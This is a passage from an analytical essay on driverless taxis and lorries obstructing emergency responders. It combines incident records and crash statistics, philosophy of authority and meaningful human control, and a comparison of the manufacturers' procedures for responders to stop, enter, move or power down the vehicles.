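| 2023 | About ten taxis stalled together in North Beach | Control |
| 2024 (hearing) | Cars stopped suddenly, impeding traffic and causing accidents | Control, planning |
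| 2024 (hearing) | A car blocked emergency vehicles responding to a mass shooting | Control, planning |
| 2024 (hearing) | Cars drove through emergency scenes and into fallen wires | Perception |
| 2024 (hearing) | A car drove away from police during a stop | Perception, control |
| 2024 (hearing) | A car dragged a pedestrian whom a human driver had hit | Perception, control |
| 2024 | Cars that pulled over in a storm in Austin partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp | Planning |
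| 2025 | A delivery robot blocked a fire engine | Perception, planning |
| 2026 | A car blocked an ambulance at the Austin shooting | Perception, planning |

Seven of the eleven entries have two labels, and no part of the system stands out as the usual cause. The labels are also rough, educated guesses, because Tandon and colleagues worked from outside accounts and did not have the cars' logs. For example, they labeled the 2022 police stop "control," but one remedy they propose is for the car to understand spoken instructions, which has little to do with steering or braking.

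The survey's main finding is that stopping can itself be the hazard. The Austin storm is a clear example, because the cars pulled over for the weather, as designed, but stopped in other people's way. The 2026 shooting is less clear. Tandon and colleagues attribute the blocked ambulance to the car's fallback behaviour, whereas Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026) reports that the car was picking up a passenger. If so, choosing a better emergency stopping place might not have helped, and the remedy would be to refuse pick-ups near a shooting.

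The case of the dragged pedestrian fits the finding even less well. Tandon and colleagues present it as a sudden stop that made matters worse, but Koopman and Widen say the car had already stopped after hitting the pedestrian, lost track of the person, and then pulled over with the person underneath. The harm they describe came from moving again. A rule that made cars clear the lane more readily would help an ambulance crew but could kill someone under the car.

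All eleven entries describe something going wrong, so they cannot show how often a stop prevents a crash. Tandon and colleagues call the entries a small sample meant to be representative, but do not explain how they chose them. Five come from a single hearing in April 2024, and some of those describe events from 2023.

### What the counts leave open

The public counts of incidents are too patchy to show whether things are improving. In July 2026 San Francisco's fire department said it had 31 internal reports about driverless cars, each written by an officer and sent to a deputy chief. The department did not say what period the reports covered or whether it had counted them in the same way as the earlier 74, so the two figures do not show a decline. Mayor Lurie said the same month that things had improved over the last couple of years, which is hard to reconcile with the fire chief's reported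 complaint in April.

Austin's staff update a public log of autonomous vehicle incidents each week, using information from other city departments and residents' service requests, according to City of Austin's *Autonomous Vehicles*. The log held 230 reports in early March 2026 and 248 by the end of April, or about one new report every three days. That rate is slightly above the average since 2023, but the fleet had grown and the shooting had made people more likely to report problems. City officials say that nobody independently verifies the entries. Cars had blocked traffic or ignored police directions in a quarter of the entries from July 2023 to June 2026, according to an *Austin American-Statesman* article quoted in Off the Kuff's *More robotaxi safety issues*. The rest include crashes and near misses.

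These figures run only to July 2026, so they predate most of Tesla's expansion in Texas. Austin's log will have grown since.

Reports can also miss most of what happens. During the San Francisco outage, Waymo's cars logged 1,593 long stops, and the city found 42 reported incidents. Many of the other stops were probably harmless, since the total includes cars waiting in ordinary congestion. But SFMTA says its staff put emergency work ahead of paperwork, so the records may be least complete for the worst hours.

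Even a complete count of incidents would have to be divided by something, such as miles driven or emergency vehicles encountered, to give a rate. Seventy-four incidents might be a lot for a small fleet and very few for a large one. Waymo has reportedly said that its cars encounter active emergency vehicles 50,000 times a week in California. The source, Live in the Future's *Waymo Handles 50,000 Emergency Vehicle Encounters a Week*, is weak, and the figure probably includes many cars that merely passed a siren going the other way. If it is roughly right and one encounter in 10,000 went badly, California would have five bad encounters a week. Nobody outside Waymo can calculate the actual rate. The company knows when and where its cars stopped but treats the detailed records as confidential, and San Francisco has asked the utilities commission to make them public.

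There is no good comparison with human drivers either, because the research that compares the two covers crashes. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, had to remove hundreds of redundant records and adjust for companies' stricter reporting to make a fair comparison. Such a study would not count it against the company if a car stopped in front of an ambulance without crashing.

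Koopman and Widen acknowledge that human drivers make every kind of mistake on their list. But a fire crew that loses 20 seconds to a confused motorist is unlikely to report it, while a driverless car that causes the same delay may make the news. This probably makes driverless cars look worse than they are. However, human drivers seldom all fail at once for the same reason, as Waymo's cars did during the outage, and comparing average failure rates would not capture that.

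## Legitimate authority and the claim that responders must keep control

In the Dallas incident, Waymo's remote assistant asked Deputy Constable Jonathan Banda for his agency and badge number before letting him move the car. Banda had the right to clear the street but needed the assistant to let him move the car, even though the assistant had no standing to decide which streets the firefighters needed. This problem hardly arises with a human driver, because the person who ought to obey also controls the car.

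### Authority, power and control

Control over a vehicle is the ability to determine what it does. A thief with the key to a car controls it without authority, and an officer can have authority over the car without being able to control it. Power is the ability to get people to do things, by whatever means. A robber who points a gun at a taxi driver has power over the driver. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart would have said that the driver is obliged to pull over but has no obligation to. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Obligation and Authority* (2003) explains, penalties normally reinforce a duty rather than create one.

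Legitimate authority is a right to give orders that others ought to follow. People sometimes obey a person who has no such right, as pedestrians in Bickman's experiment did when a fake guard told them to give away a dime. Philosophers say that someone has de facto authority when people generally obey them because they believe they have a right to command, whether or not that right exists.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) also distinguishes being justified in giving and enforcing orders from having the power to impose duties on others. A firefighter may be justified in breaking a car's window and pushing the car away from a hydrant even if nobody else has a duty to help. If the fleet operator has to move the car because the firefighter says so, the order has created a new duty.

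### Why an order counts as a reason

People usually decide what to do on the merits, but an order gives them a reason that depends on who gave it and not on what it requires. Hart called such reasons content-independent. Adams's *In Defense of Content-Independence* illustrates this with a parent who sends a child to bed and, when asked why, answers "Because I told you to." The child would also have to obey if the parent said "eat your peas", but would not have to go to bed because a stranger said so. In the same way, a driver has as much reason to follow an officer who points left as one who points right, and no duty to follow a bystander, even if the bystander's advice is good.

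Threats work differently, because your reason to comply depends entirely on the penalty. Adams compares a robber who threatens to kill you if you don't hand over your wallet with one who threatens to poke you weakly in the arm. If a fleet operator moves its cars for the police only when the fine is high enough, it is treating the officer's order as a threat.

For an order to work in this way, people must be able to recognise it without first judging whether it is a good one. Otherwise, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is no difference between an order and advice. A remote assistant who asks an officer to explain why the street must be cleared is treating the order as advice, whereas asking for a badge number checks where the order comes from. The Dallas assistant therefore asked a proper sort of question, but the exchange took too long.

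Hart's idea explains how orders work but not why anybody should follow them. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz took up that problem, which he describes in the abstract of *The Problem of Authority* as the possible justification of "subjecting one's will to that of another". His answer, known as the service conception, is that an authority is legitimate if it serves the people who obey it. Its core is the normal justification thesis, which holds that one person has authority over another if the second is likely to comply better with the reasons that already apply to them by following the first person's directives than by trying to act on those reasons directly.

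Two further theses complete the account. Under the dependence thesis, an order should rest on reasons that its recipient already has. Under the pre-emption thesis, the order replaces those reasons and is not simply weighed alongside them. *The Service Conception* (Kirby, 2017) adds what Raz called the independence condition, which requires that acting correctly on the matter be more important than deciding for oneself. Choosing a lane at a crash scene easily meets this condition, unlike choosing friends.

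The driver whom an officer waves past an overturned van already has reasons to avoid a collision, to let ambulances through and to get home. The officer knows that a colleague has closed the oncoming lane, which the driver cannot see, so she will do better by following the wave than by judging the junction herself. Once she accepts the order, she doesn't need to weigh the red light again. Raz also thought that the ability to coordinate people was a major source of legitimacy, if not the main one. For example, one officer could clear a street that ten drivers might jam even if each picked a sensible gap.

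Authority is therefore piecemeal. A police officer's advantage covers the lanes around the incident, so the officer's authority covers those lanes but not, for example, a passenger's choice of destination. Authority also has to be recognisable. Kirby quotes Raz as writing that "the legitimacy of an authority must be knowable to its subjects", though Kirby finds other passages in Raz that point the opposite way. A human driver can usually recognise an officer's authority from a uniform and a patrol car, but someone has to build an equivalent for a driverless car.

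The philosopher Stephen Darwall objects that knowing better does not give anyone a right to command. A client might grow richer by following a financial adviser's every instruction, but the adviser has no standing to demand this, and the client does not have to answer to the adviser for refusing. Likewise, a navigation app with data on every traffic jam in the city has no right to command drivers. An officer's right to give orders must therefore rest on more than having a better view.

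Functionalist theories of authority, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, offer a plausible answer. Some ends are so urgent, and so dependent on people acting together, that whoever runs the common effort may require others to join in, whether or not they have agreed to. Getting ambulances to the injured seems to be such an end. The law must then establish who runs the effort, because several self-appointed commanders would leave a street as uncoordinated as if no one were in charge.

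### Who has the duty to obey

An empty car probably can't have a duty to obey an officer who shouts "go forward" at it. The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff held that obeying means doing what a person says because that person says it. Darwall argued that authority also implies that someone must answer for disobedience, and a car can't explain itself or take the blame. But a government that issues an order is usually satisfied if people do as it requires, whatever their motives. A car can meet that standard if its engineers have built it to move when a responder tells it to.

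A remote assistant can understand an order, accept it and deserve blame for ignoring it, but has a duty to do only what they are able to do. If the car's software rejects every path the assistant proposes, or if fifty other cars are waiting for the same assistant, it would be unfair to blame the assistant when the car blocks an ambulance.

The company decides how many assistants are on shift, what the software will accept and whether anyone answers the emergency line. It therefore has the main duty, which is to ensure that when a responder gives an order to one of its cars, the car or a member of staff carries it out. The company must do most of this work before an emergency starts. The assistant has the narrower duty to act on an order that arrives, or to pass it on at once. When a car ignores an officer's gesture, whether the company met its duty depends on whether it gave the officer another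 way to get the order carried out.

### Meaningful human control

A second body of theory concerns what it takes for people to control a machine that acts by itself. It began with autonomous weapons, where campaigners and governments demanded "meaningful human control" over the use of force without agreeing on what the phrase meant. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to turn the phrase into requirements that engineers can design for, and discussed self-driving cars as a civilian case.

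Putting a person somewhere in the process is not enough to give them meaningful control. Someone who just presses a button whenever a light comes on does not have it. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* gives the usual reasons: operators have little information and little time, and they tend to accept whatever the machine proposes. A remote assistant on a busy night is in much the same position.

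Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two necessary conditions. Under the tracking condition, a system must respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, and change its behaviour if those reasons change, however many layers of software lie between the people and the result. Their example is an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but would have called a husky in the snow a wolf, because it was detecting the snow that appeared in most of the wolf photographs.

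The Waymos that San Francisco's fire engines met "nose to nose" had much the same fault. Stopping for a siren is often correct, but the reason to stop is to let the engine through, and a car that tracked this reason would have moved aside before stopping.

The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand what it can do, how it may affect the world, and that others may rightly hold them responsible. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, stresses that a company cannot meet this condition just by naming somebody. The person needs suitable training and a practical way to act.

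Having a person at the wheel is neither necessary nor sufficient to meet both conditions. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains that control in this sense depends less on who operates the machine than on how well its behaviour follows the reasons of the people it is supposed to serve. A firefighter who climbs into an unfamiliar taxi can turn the wheel but may not know whether the software will start driving again. Unless the firefighter has had training, the tracing condition is hard to meet, even though a human is driving.

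By design, the theory does not specify whose reasons the machine should track. They must be human reasons, but they could be a passenger's, a programmer's or a legislator's, and they could even be bad ones. Theories of authority help answer whose reasons should count. On an ordinary trip, the car should track the passenger's destination and the rules of the road. At a fire, the incident commander's reasons replace many of these until the emergency ends.

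### A weak and a strong principle

The claim that responders must keep control can mean two things. In its weak form, it means that a responder's legitimate order to a driverless vehicle must be carried out promptly, whether the car recognises the officer's gesture, a remote assistant sends it a path or a company crew arrives with a key.

The strong form of the claim is that responders must be able to stop or move the machine themselves, without the company's permission or help. Firefighters already have this ability when they can push a delivery robot onto the pavement, but they lack it when they face a locked two-tonne taxi or a drone hovering above a burning roof.

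The weak principle requires the company to act whenever it receives an order, while the strong principle requires it to give responders the means of control in advance and then not interfere. A company with excellent staff could satisfy the weak principle but not the strong one, and nobody would notice until the phone lines failed and responders could not reach the staff.

### The argument and its premises

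The case for the principle rests on five premises.

1. In an emergency, vehicles sometimes have to do things that the ordinary rules forbid.
2. Responders have the legal task of managing the scene, and they know things about it that others do not.
3. Delay can cost lives.
4. A driverless vehicle cannot be relied on to recognise every such situation by itself.
5. An override costs less than the harm it prevents.

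Traffic law already ranks an officer's directions above a traffic light, so a car that crosses a red light on an officer's direction is still following the rules. A critic could object that cars are predictable when they follow the rules, and that fire crews need predictable traffic more than anyone. That is a good argument against letting cars decide for themselves when to ignore a red light, but not against having them obey an officer.

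Experts also seem willing to let cars bend rules for good reason. For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 experts about a car stuck behind a slow cyclist on a road with solid double yellow lines. They sorted the reasons the experts gave for the car's manoeuvres into 13 categories. The experts consistently put safety first but treated legal compliance as flexible. The sample was small and came partly from the researchers' own contacts, and the scenario involved a commuter's delay rather than an emergency. But if a commuter's delay can sometimes justify crossing a painted line, an ambulance's delay surely can.

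One objection is that the machine may have more information than the officer. A car with lidar on every side can detect a child behind its rear bumper whom an officer in front cannot see. It may also have a map of road closures that the officer has never seen. This matters on Raz's account because the officer's authority depends on the driver doing better by following the officer than by deciding alone.

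However, the officer may know that the roof is about to come down or that a second ambulance is on its way, while the car's sensors detect only what is within a few metres of its wheels. It is therefore sensible for the responder to decide where the car must go and for the software to avoid collisions on the way. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a similar arrangement in aircraft. In split-second emergencies, pilots defer by default to the automatic collision-avoidance system but can overrule it, for instance when the other pilot has obviously done so. A responder who takes the wheel of a taxi may lose the software's protection against collisions, so it's usually better to order a car to move than to drive it.

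There is little evidence that driverless cars have caused deaths by delaying responders. San Francisco's early reports did not definitively show any injury, and no medical outcome has been published for the incident in which an ambulance was delayed during the power cut. A company could fairly say that the premise relies on harm that might happen.

But emergency services plan for what might happen, and the usual safety standards capture this kind of risk poorly. Koopman and Widen point out that ISO 26262, a standard for the safety of road vehicles, defines hazards in terms of malfunctioning behaviour. A car that stops in front of an ambulance as its designers intended has not malfunctioned. A newer standard, ISO 21448, also covers gaps in the design, but they say it was still written mainly with crashes in mind. If engineers look only for harm that fits these definitions, a lack of recorded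 harm is weak evidence that there was none.

Driving software is improving quickly, and cars may one day handle emergency scenes better than most people do. But rare cases matter most, and a car that has learned to respond to sirens and cones may still be relying on the wrong feature. If the software became almost perfect, responders would seldom use the override, so it would have fewer drawbacks. They would still want it in case an entire fleet made the same mistake.

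An override takes up responders' time. When Cruise announced in October 2023 that it would let emergency crews move its cars manually, *Cruise's Solution to Robotaxis Blocking Emergency Vehicles* (Stumpf, 2023) called this a "Band-Aid fix" and said it was arguably beyond the call of duty for public servants to sit in a stuck robotaxi and drive it. This is a good objection to making responders the normal remedy, since a firefighter who is moving a taxi can't fight the fire. It doesn't justify locking them out, because a crew with access can still choose not to drive the car. The company should still pay for the responders' time and treat each use of the override as its own failure.

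Passengers also have claims, since they have paid for a trip, may be frightened and didn't ask to be near a shooting. But passengers in ordinary taxis also have to accept it when the driver follows an officer's order to take another route. On Raz's view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a duty typically excludes reasons of convenience and preference, but not every other reason. A late arrival therefore doesn't justify refusing an order, though a threat to the passenger's life may. Passengers can also fairly expect somebody to tell them what is happening and let them out before a stranger drives the car away.

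If all five premises hold, they support only the weak principle, because they show that somebody has to move the car promptly, and that could still be the company. The strong principle needs the further premise that the company cannot always act in time. The waits for Waymo's staff in Dallas and during the San Francisco power cut are decent evidence for this premise. Better staffing would have shortened both waits, but a disaster can increase the demand for help while cutting the connection to it, and more staff would not restore a failed phone network.

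The strong principle therefore seems right for the simplest orders (stop, stay stopped and clear the lane), because responders need them most urgently and can judge the result by looking. It is much less convincing for orders to a whole fleet, which no officer can carry out by hand.

### Whether safer driving changes the balance

The most serious objection is that a strict override rule could slow the spread of driverless cars, which could do more harm than good if the cars prevent far more injuries than they cause by getting in the way. This objection is based on crash statistics. Most of the evidence concerns Waymo, and some of it comes from the company itself.

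In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared roughly 50 million miles of Waymo driving with human driving. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). A 2025 study in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, which Waymo summarised, covered 56.7 million miles and reported results for eleven types of crash. The biggest improvement was in collisions between vehicles at junctions, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a 2024 study that counted insurance claims instead. Waymo has also published its own figures through June 2026.

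| Evidence | Waymo miles (millions) | Difference from human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance claims, 2024 | 25.3 | 88% fewer property-damage claims, 92% fewer injury claims |
| Study by crash type, 2025 | 56.7 | 96% fewer injury crashes at junctions; 92% fewer that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists |
| Insurance Institute, 2026 | about 50 | 68% fewer crashes |
| Waymo's own analysis, to June 2026 | more than 270 | 82% fewer injury crashes, 95% fewer with serious injury or worse |

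These studies count different things, so their percentages don't show a trend, and they cover much of the same driving. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, warns that crash data are much harder to sort through for automated vehicles than for human drivers. But the insurance study also compared Waymo with newer human-driven cars, which have more safety technology, and still found 86 per cent fewer property-damage claims and 90 per cent fewer injury claims, differences too large to explain away easily.

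Waymo's safety advantage varies by city. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that the Insurance Institute found 76 per cent fewer crashes in Phoenix and 71 per cent fewer in Los Angeles, but only 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singles out Austin as an exception. San Francisco and Austin are also the cities where responders have complained most about driverless cars. That may be a coincidence, or dense, chaotic streets may make both problems worse.

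Waymo estimated in an earlier update that its fleet, then driving over four million miles a week, was preventing about one serious-injury crash every eight days, or around 45 a year. Blocked ambulances and fire engines would have to cause about 45 additional serious injuries a year to cancel this out, and the harm on record is nowhere near that. Anyone who wants driverless cars banned because they obstruct responders has to address this rough comparison.

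But the number doesn't show that responders shouldn't have an override. Waymo's cars avoid crashes because of how they drive on millions of ordinary miles, and a firefighter who moves one out of an ambulance's path doesn't change how they drive on those miles. The objection would work only if an override were so expensive or dangerous that companies withdrew their cars, and I know of no evidence for this.

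 Waymo already lets officers drive its cars in an emergency, and its fleet has kept growing.

Koopman and Widen add that driving more safely than the average human is not enough to make a vehicle acceptably safe, partly because a reduction in total harm can hide a transfer of risk from some people to others. A patient whose ambulance is delayed by a Waymo gains nothing from the car's having avoided a pedestrian elsewhere. If somebody had moved the car, the patient could have been spared the delay without putting the pedestrian at risk.

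### Three hard cases

Suppose a patrol officer waves a driverless taxi south out of a crowded junction while a fire captain further along holds up a hand to stop it, because a crew is about to run a hose across the lane. Both hold the right kind of office, so content-independence cannot settle which order to follow. On Raz's account, neither order seems to have its usual force for the moment, because contrary orders do not coordinate anyone. Kozlovski similarly argues that even after a system has weighed all the relevant reasons, they may not favour a single course of action, and that its designers need to plan for this.

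When two responders give conflicting orders, a human driver would probably stop, point one responder to the other and let them sort it out. The car should similarly hold still, unless that is dangerous, and tell both responders that their orders conflict. Whoever commands the scene then decides. The company shouldn't pick the order that suits it. It also can't be expected to work out the chain of command in a few seconds, so the agencies need to tell it beforehand whose orders take priority.

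In the second case, an officer diverts traffic down a side road without knowing that the underpass at the bottom has flooded. A taxi carrying a passenger detects deep water ahead. Adams, following Raz, argues that some mistaken orders must be binding, because an authority that people obey only when they agree with it is useless. If the diversion merely added ten minutes, the car should take it. But Raz also allows for clear cases in which a person should disregard an order, and driving a passenger into deep water is one, because it would defeat the officer's aim of keeping people safe.

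If low confidence that an order is safe were enough to justify refusing it, a cautious machine could refuse almost any order. A car should therefore refuse only when it has good evidence that obeying would put somebody in grave danger. It should also report immediately why it has stopped, so that the officer can send the next car another way. A mistaken order doesn't reduce the officer's authority over the rest of the junction.

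In the third case, an officer tells an empty taxi to give up a parking space because the officer wants the space for a private car. The order comes from a person in uniform and concerns traffic, but it serves no public purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a manager whose authority covers only employees' duties in the workplace. An officer's authority is limited in a similar way and does not cover private errands.

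However, a driverless car cannot distinguish an officer who wants to park from one who is making room for an ambulance. If the company demanded proof of an emergency each time, it would delay every genuine order to catch a few bad ones. When an order causes little disruption, the better course is to comply, keep a record and make any complaint afterwards. For a more disruptive order, such as one that closes a whole district to a fleet, responders should give their reasons at the time. An ordinary traffic stop doesn't require an emergency, because the police have other legal grounds for it, but those grounds don't entitle an officer to take over the car.

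### Conditions for a legitimate order

These cases and theories suggest five conditions that an order to override a driverless vehicle should meet.

| Condition | What it requires | When to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Office | The person holds a post with legal power to direct traffic or manage emergencies | Before acting |
| Jurisdiction | The order concerns a place and a subject that the post covers | Before acting, in outline |
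| Emergency purpose | The order helps to protect people or property at an incident | Presume it at the time, review it later |
| Proportion | The burden on passengers and others is no heavier than the purpose justifies | Refuse at the time only for clear and grave danger |
| Accountability | The responder can be identified and has to answer for the order | Record it at the time, review it later |

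The office condition comes from Hart's view that an order binds because of its source, and from Raz's requirement that people be able to recognise an authority. The jurisdiction condition reflects Raz's view that authority is piecemeal, so a firefighter's right to clear a hydrant in Austin gives no authority over taxis in Dallas. The purpose and proportion conditions both follow from the idea that orders should serve reasons people already have. In the floodwater case, an order plainly stops serving those reasons.

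Accountability addresses Darwall's worry about standing, and it must apply to both sides. If a fleet operator must answer for refusing an order, the responder who gave it must answer for misusing the power. Otherwise the company would have good reason to argue about the merits of the order on the spot, and an emergency leaves no time for that. The responder's accountability also matters more as responders gain direct control. A remote assistant can refuse to send a car into a flooded underpass, but not once an officer has taken the wheel.

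## Stopping, moving and taking over a vehicle on the spot

Before an officer can drive a driverless car, the car must stop, stay stopped and allow manual control. Industrial machines have long had a standard way to do the first two, a red emergency stop button that anyone nearby can press without asking the manufacturer.

### The industrial emergency stop

ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, requires that a single human action trigger the stop and that the stop override all the machine's other functions. The button is red on a yellow background and latches when pressed. The stop stays in force until somebody deliberately resets the button. Resetting it must not restart the machine; restarting requires a separate command.

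IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories:

- Category 0 cuts the power to the motors at once.
- Category 1 brakes the machine under control and then cuts the power.
- Category 2 brakes the machine under control and leaves the power on.

An emergency stop must belong to category 0 or 1, so that a fault in the controls cannot set the motors going again.

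Stopping a lathe bolted to a factory floor is enough to make it safe, because the danger comes from its movement. But even in a factory, stopping is not always enough. A worker whose hand is caught between two rollers needs the rollers to open, so ISO 13850 forbids an emergency stop from interfering with the release of a trapped person.

A stationary car can still be in the way at an emergency scene. An emergency stop would not have freed the Waymo that got stuck on a fire hose in Austin, and a stop that locks the brakes and cuts the motors can make a car harder to move afterwards. The taxi company Motional fits its Ioniq 5 with a red stop button and tells responders to make sure the button is pulled up again before they try to drive.

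When a driverless taxi pulls over for the police, the stop resembles a category 2 stop because the car keeps its power. The company can remotely order the car to drive on, which helps clear a lane, but a paramedic kneeling in front of it depends on software and a remote employee to keep it still.

### What responders have to do

The procedures differ considerably across four responder interaction plans: Waymo's *Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2025), for the Jaguar I-PACE; Tesla's *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan* (2025), for the Model Y; Zoox's *Law Enforcement Interaction Plan* (2025); and Kodiak's *First Responder Interaction Plan*, for driverless lorries.

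Responders can recognise a driverless vehicle by sight, without the company having to unlock anything. Waymo's white Jaguar has a large sensor assembly on the roof. Tesla's taxi looks much like any other Model Y except for its gold "Robotaxi" lettering and the empty driver's seat. A Zoox has the same shape at both ends and can drive off in either direction, so it is unsafe to assume that one end is the back. Kodiak's lorries carry sensor pods where the wing mirrors would be.

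Responders need to confirm that the vehicle will stay put, but each company uses its own signals, and an officer who knows one company's lights could easily misread another's. On a Tesla, hazard lights flashing at about twice the normal rate mean that the automated driving system is off. They also flash rapidly when the car has lost its connection and is still looking for somewhere to pull over, so a responder has to wait until it has parked. On a Waymo, ordinary hazard lights come on whenever the car has pulled over or stood still for a while, but the letter P on the instrument panel is a better sign. A Zoox shows green lights while it is driving itself, and orange, purple or no lights when it is not. Kodiak's lorries flash amber beacons.

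A responder can keep a Waymo or a Tesla from moving by opening any door and leaving it open. This works without the company's help, but Tesla wants responders to wait for its staff to confirm that the system is off before they do much to the car. Tesla also asks them to "cage" the car by blocking it on all sides, within view of its cameras, and then to chock the wheels.

On a Kodiak lorry, a switch in a box on the driver's side of the cab disables the automation once the lorry has stopped. Kodiak advises responders to approach from the passenger side, away from passing traffic, but on a motorway shoulder a responder has to walk round to the traffic side to reach the switch. Only Zoox staff, remote or on the scene, can switch off a Zoox vehicle's automation, though a responder can chock its wheels.

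**Opening the vehicle.** Waymo can unlock its doors remotely, and responders may break a window if they can't wait. When the police stop an empty Tesla, its passenger doors unlock and its front windows roll down automatically. A Zoox has an outside button that opens the doors when it glows green. If the button fails, a responder can break the glass beside the door and pull a release handle. The keys to a Kodiak cab are in a lockbox on the outside, but the responder must call the company for the combination.

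In a Waymo that is driving itself, the gear selector, parking brake and power button do not respond to a person in the driver's seat. Pressing the disengage buttons on the steering wheel only starts a call. To drive the car, the responder asks Waymo's staff to authorise manual mode, shows identification if they request it, and then tries to shift gear to check that the change has worked. A bulletin from the Culver City Police Department (2024) in California summarises this procedure for patrol officers, and the request to the company is still the central step.

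Tesla asks responders to let its staff try moving the car remotely first. If that fails, a uniformed responder holds a badge up to a camera in the pillar between the front and rear doors, and an employee grants access to the controls. The responder must then press the brake to wake the car and select a gear on a touchscreen or an overhead panel, so Tesla recommends learning the layout beforehand. Kodiak describes no procedure for a responder to drive its lorries and sends its own team.

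Companies' rules on **pushing and towing** their vehicles conflict. If responders can't reach Waymo in an emergency, they may use any appropriate means to get the car off the road, though this will probably damage its sensors. Zoox lets responders push its vehicle with a police car's bumper if none of its team is there to help. Tesla warns that pushing a car can overheat the motor unless the car is in neutral or "Tow Mode", which Tesla staff normally have to select. Kodiak says that nobody should ever push its lorries and that only a heavy-duty tow truck should tow them.

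**Firefighters cut the high-voltage power** before cutting into an electric car or when a battery may burn. In a Waymo, they cut two cables under the bonnet, then lift the rear seat and turn a key to disconnect the main battery. In a Tesla, they cut a marked loop of wire in two places, so that the ends can't touch, and wait two minutes. The loop is under the bonnet, which Tesla has to open remotely if the car is locked and has power. Firefighters can also cut the loop behind a fixed rear side window. A Zoox disconnects its own battery within five seconds if an airbag goes off. Otherwise only the company can disconnect it. The battery itself remains dangerous in all three cars. The car can't be driven after the power is cut, so a crew should move it first if that is safe.

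The table shows when responders need the company's help.

| Action | Waymo Jaguar | Tesla Model Y | Zoox | Kodiak lorry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disable automated driving | No, open a door | No, open a door | Yes | No, use the switch |
| Get inside | No, if they break a window | No, if they break a window | No, use the button or handle | Yes, for the lockbox code |
| Drive it | Yes | Yes | Impossible, no controls | Yes |
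| Push it | No, in an emergency | Yes, for neutral or Tow Mode | No, but may damage sensors | Forbidden |
| Cut high-voltage power | No | No, through the rear side window | Yes, unless an airbag has gone off | Not covered |

Without the company's help, responders can stop three of the four vehicles from driving off, but they cannot drive any of them. Other designs are possible. If Motional's staff are unavailable, a responder can take over its car by turning a key to manual mode. *First Responder Quick Reference* (2026), from the lorry developer Torc, describes a yellow "Emergency Manual Override" button on the dashboard that disables the automated driving system. Torc asks responders to call first and chock the wheels, but the button needs no code. Bot Auto's *First Responder Interaction Plan* tells responders to pull out the lorry's two parking-brake knobs and put it in neutral.

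### How long a takeover takes

A San Francisco firefighter said in 2023 that it took ten minutes to take over a driverless car manually. Some takeovers in 2026 were faster. An Austin officer moved the Waymo on Nueces Street within a minute and a half of reaching it, and the exchange in Dallas took about three and a half minutes. These are single cases, and neither companies nor fire departments seem to publish typical times.

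Talking to the company probably accounts for most of the delay, since opening a door and selecting a gear take seconds. According to Axios, video from Austin shows the officer speaking to the company through the car's speaker, and the car leaving only after at least a minute. The wait therefore depends on how quickly somebody answers and what they ask. Mary Ellen Carroll, the head of San Francisco's emergency management department, testified that one member of the city's emergency staff was on hold for nearly an hour during the power cut in December 2025, Futurism reported.

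NFPA 1710, a standard for American fire departments with full-time crews, sets a common target of no more than four minutes on the road for the first engine. Waiting behind a car for as long as the Dallas exchange lasted would make a four-minute journey almost twice as long. The Austin time would add less delay, but an officer has to be there to deal with the car, and that officer was also needed at a shooting.

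None of the four plans sets a time limit for handing over the controls. Compliance with such a limit would be easy to check, since the company's systems presumably record when a call begins and when the controls unlock.

### Vehicles without a steering wheel

A Zoox has two facing benches and no steering wheel, so a firefighter can't get in and drive it. If it can't move under its own power, the recovery crew must chock the wheels, attach straps to the suspension, put wheeled skates under all four tyres and winch the 2,650-kilogram car onto a flatbed lorry. They need the skates because even Zoox's team on the scene can't release the electronic parking brake. This is a reasonable way to collect a broken-down vehicle after an incident, but it is far too slow when an ambulance is waiting behind it.

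Tesla's Cybercab will make this problem more common because it has no pedals. Tesla's August 2025 plan describes only the Model Y, and its procedure for handing the controls to a responder who shows a badge won't work in a car without pedals. To move such a car, the company can drive or guide it remotely, responders can push it, or engineers can give people at the scene another way to move it.

Responders could move a driverless taxi with a control like those used for industrial robots. A technician working close to a robot carries a handheld control with an enabling switch. The robot moves slowly while the technician holds the switch in its middle position, and stops if they let go or squeeze hard in alarm. A taxi could have a similar control behind a locked panel near each door. The responder would choose a direction and hold the switch, and the car would creep that way while its sensors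 continued to check for people. This would suit clearing a lane, which usually requires moving the car only a few metres, and would keep the collision protection that a responder loses by driving manually.

Pushing the vehicle is the simplest substitute, but a heavy taxi with its parking brake on is hard to move even with a patrol car, and may be damaged. If vehicles without manual controls had a brake release that responders could reach from outside, a few people could roll one to the kerb on level ground. The release would need a lock and a warning about slopes, since a car that rolls freely is also a hazard.

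### Passengers, flat batteries and lost connections

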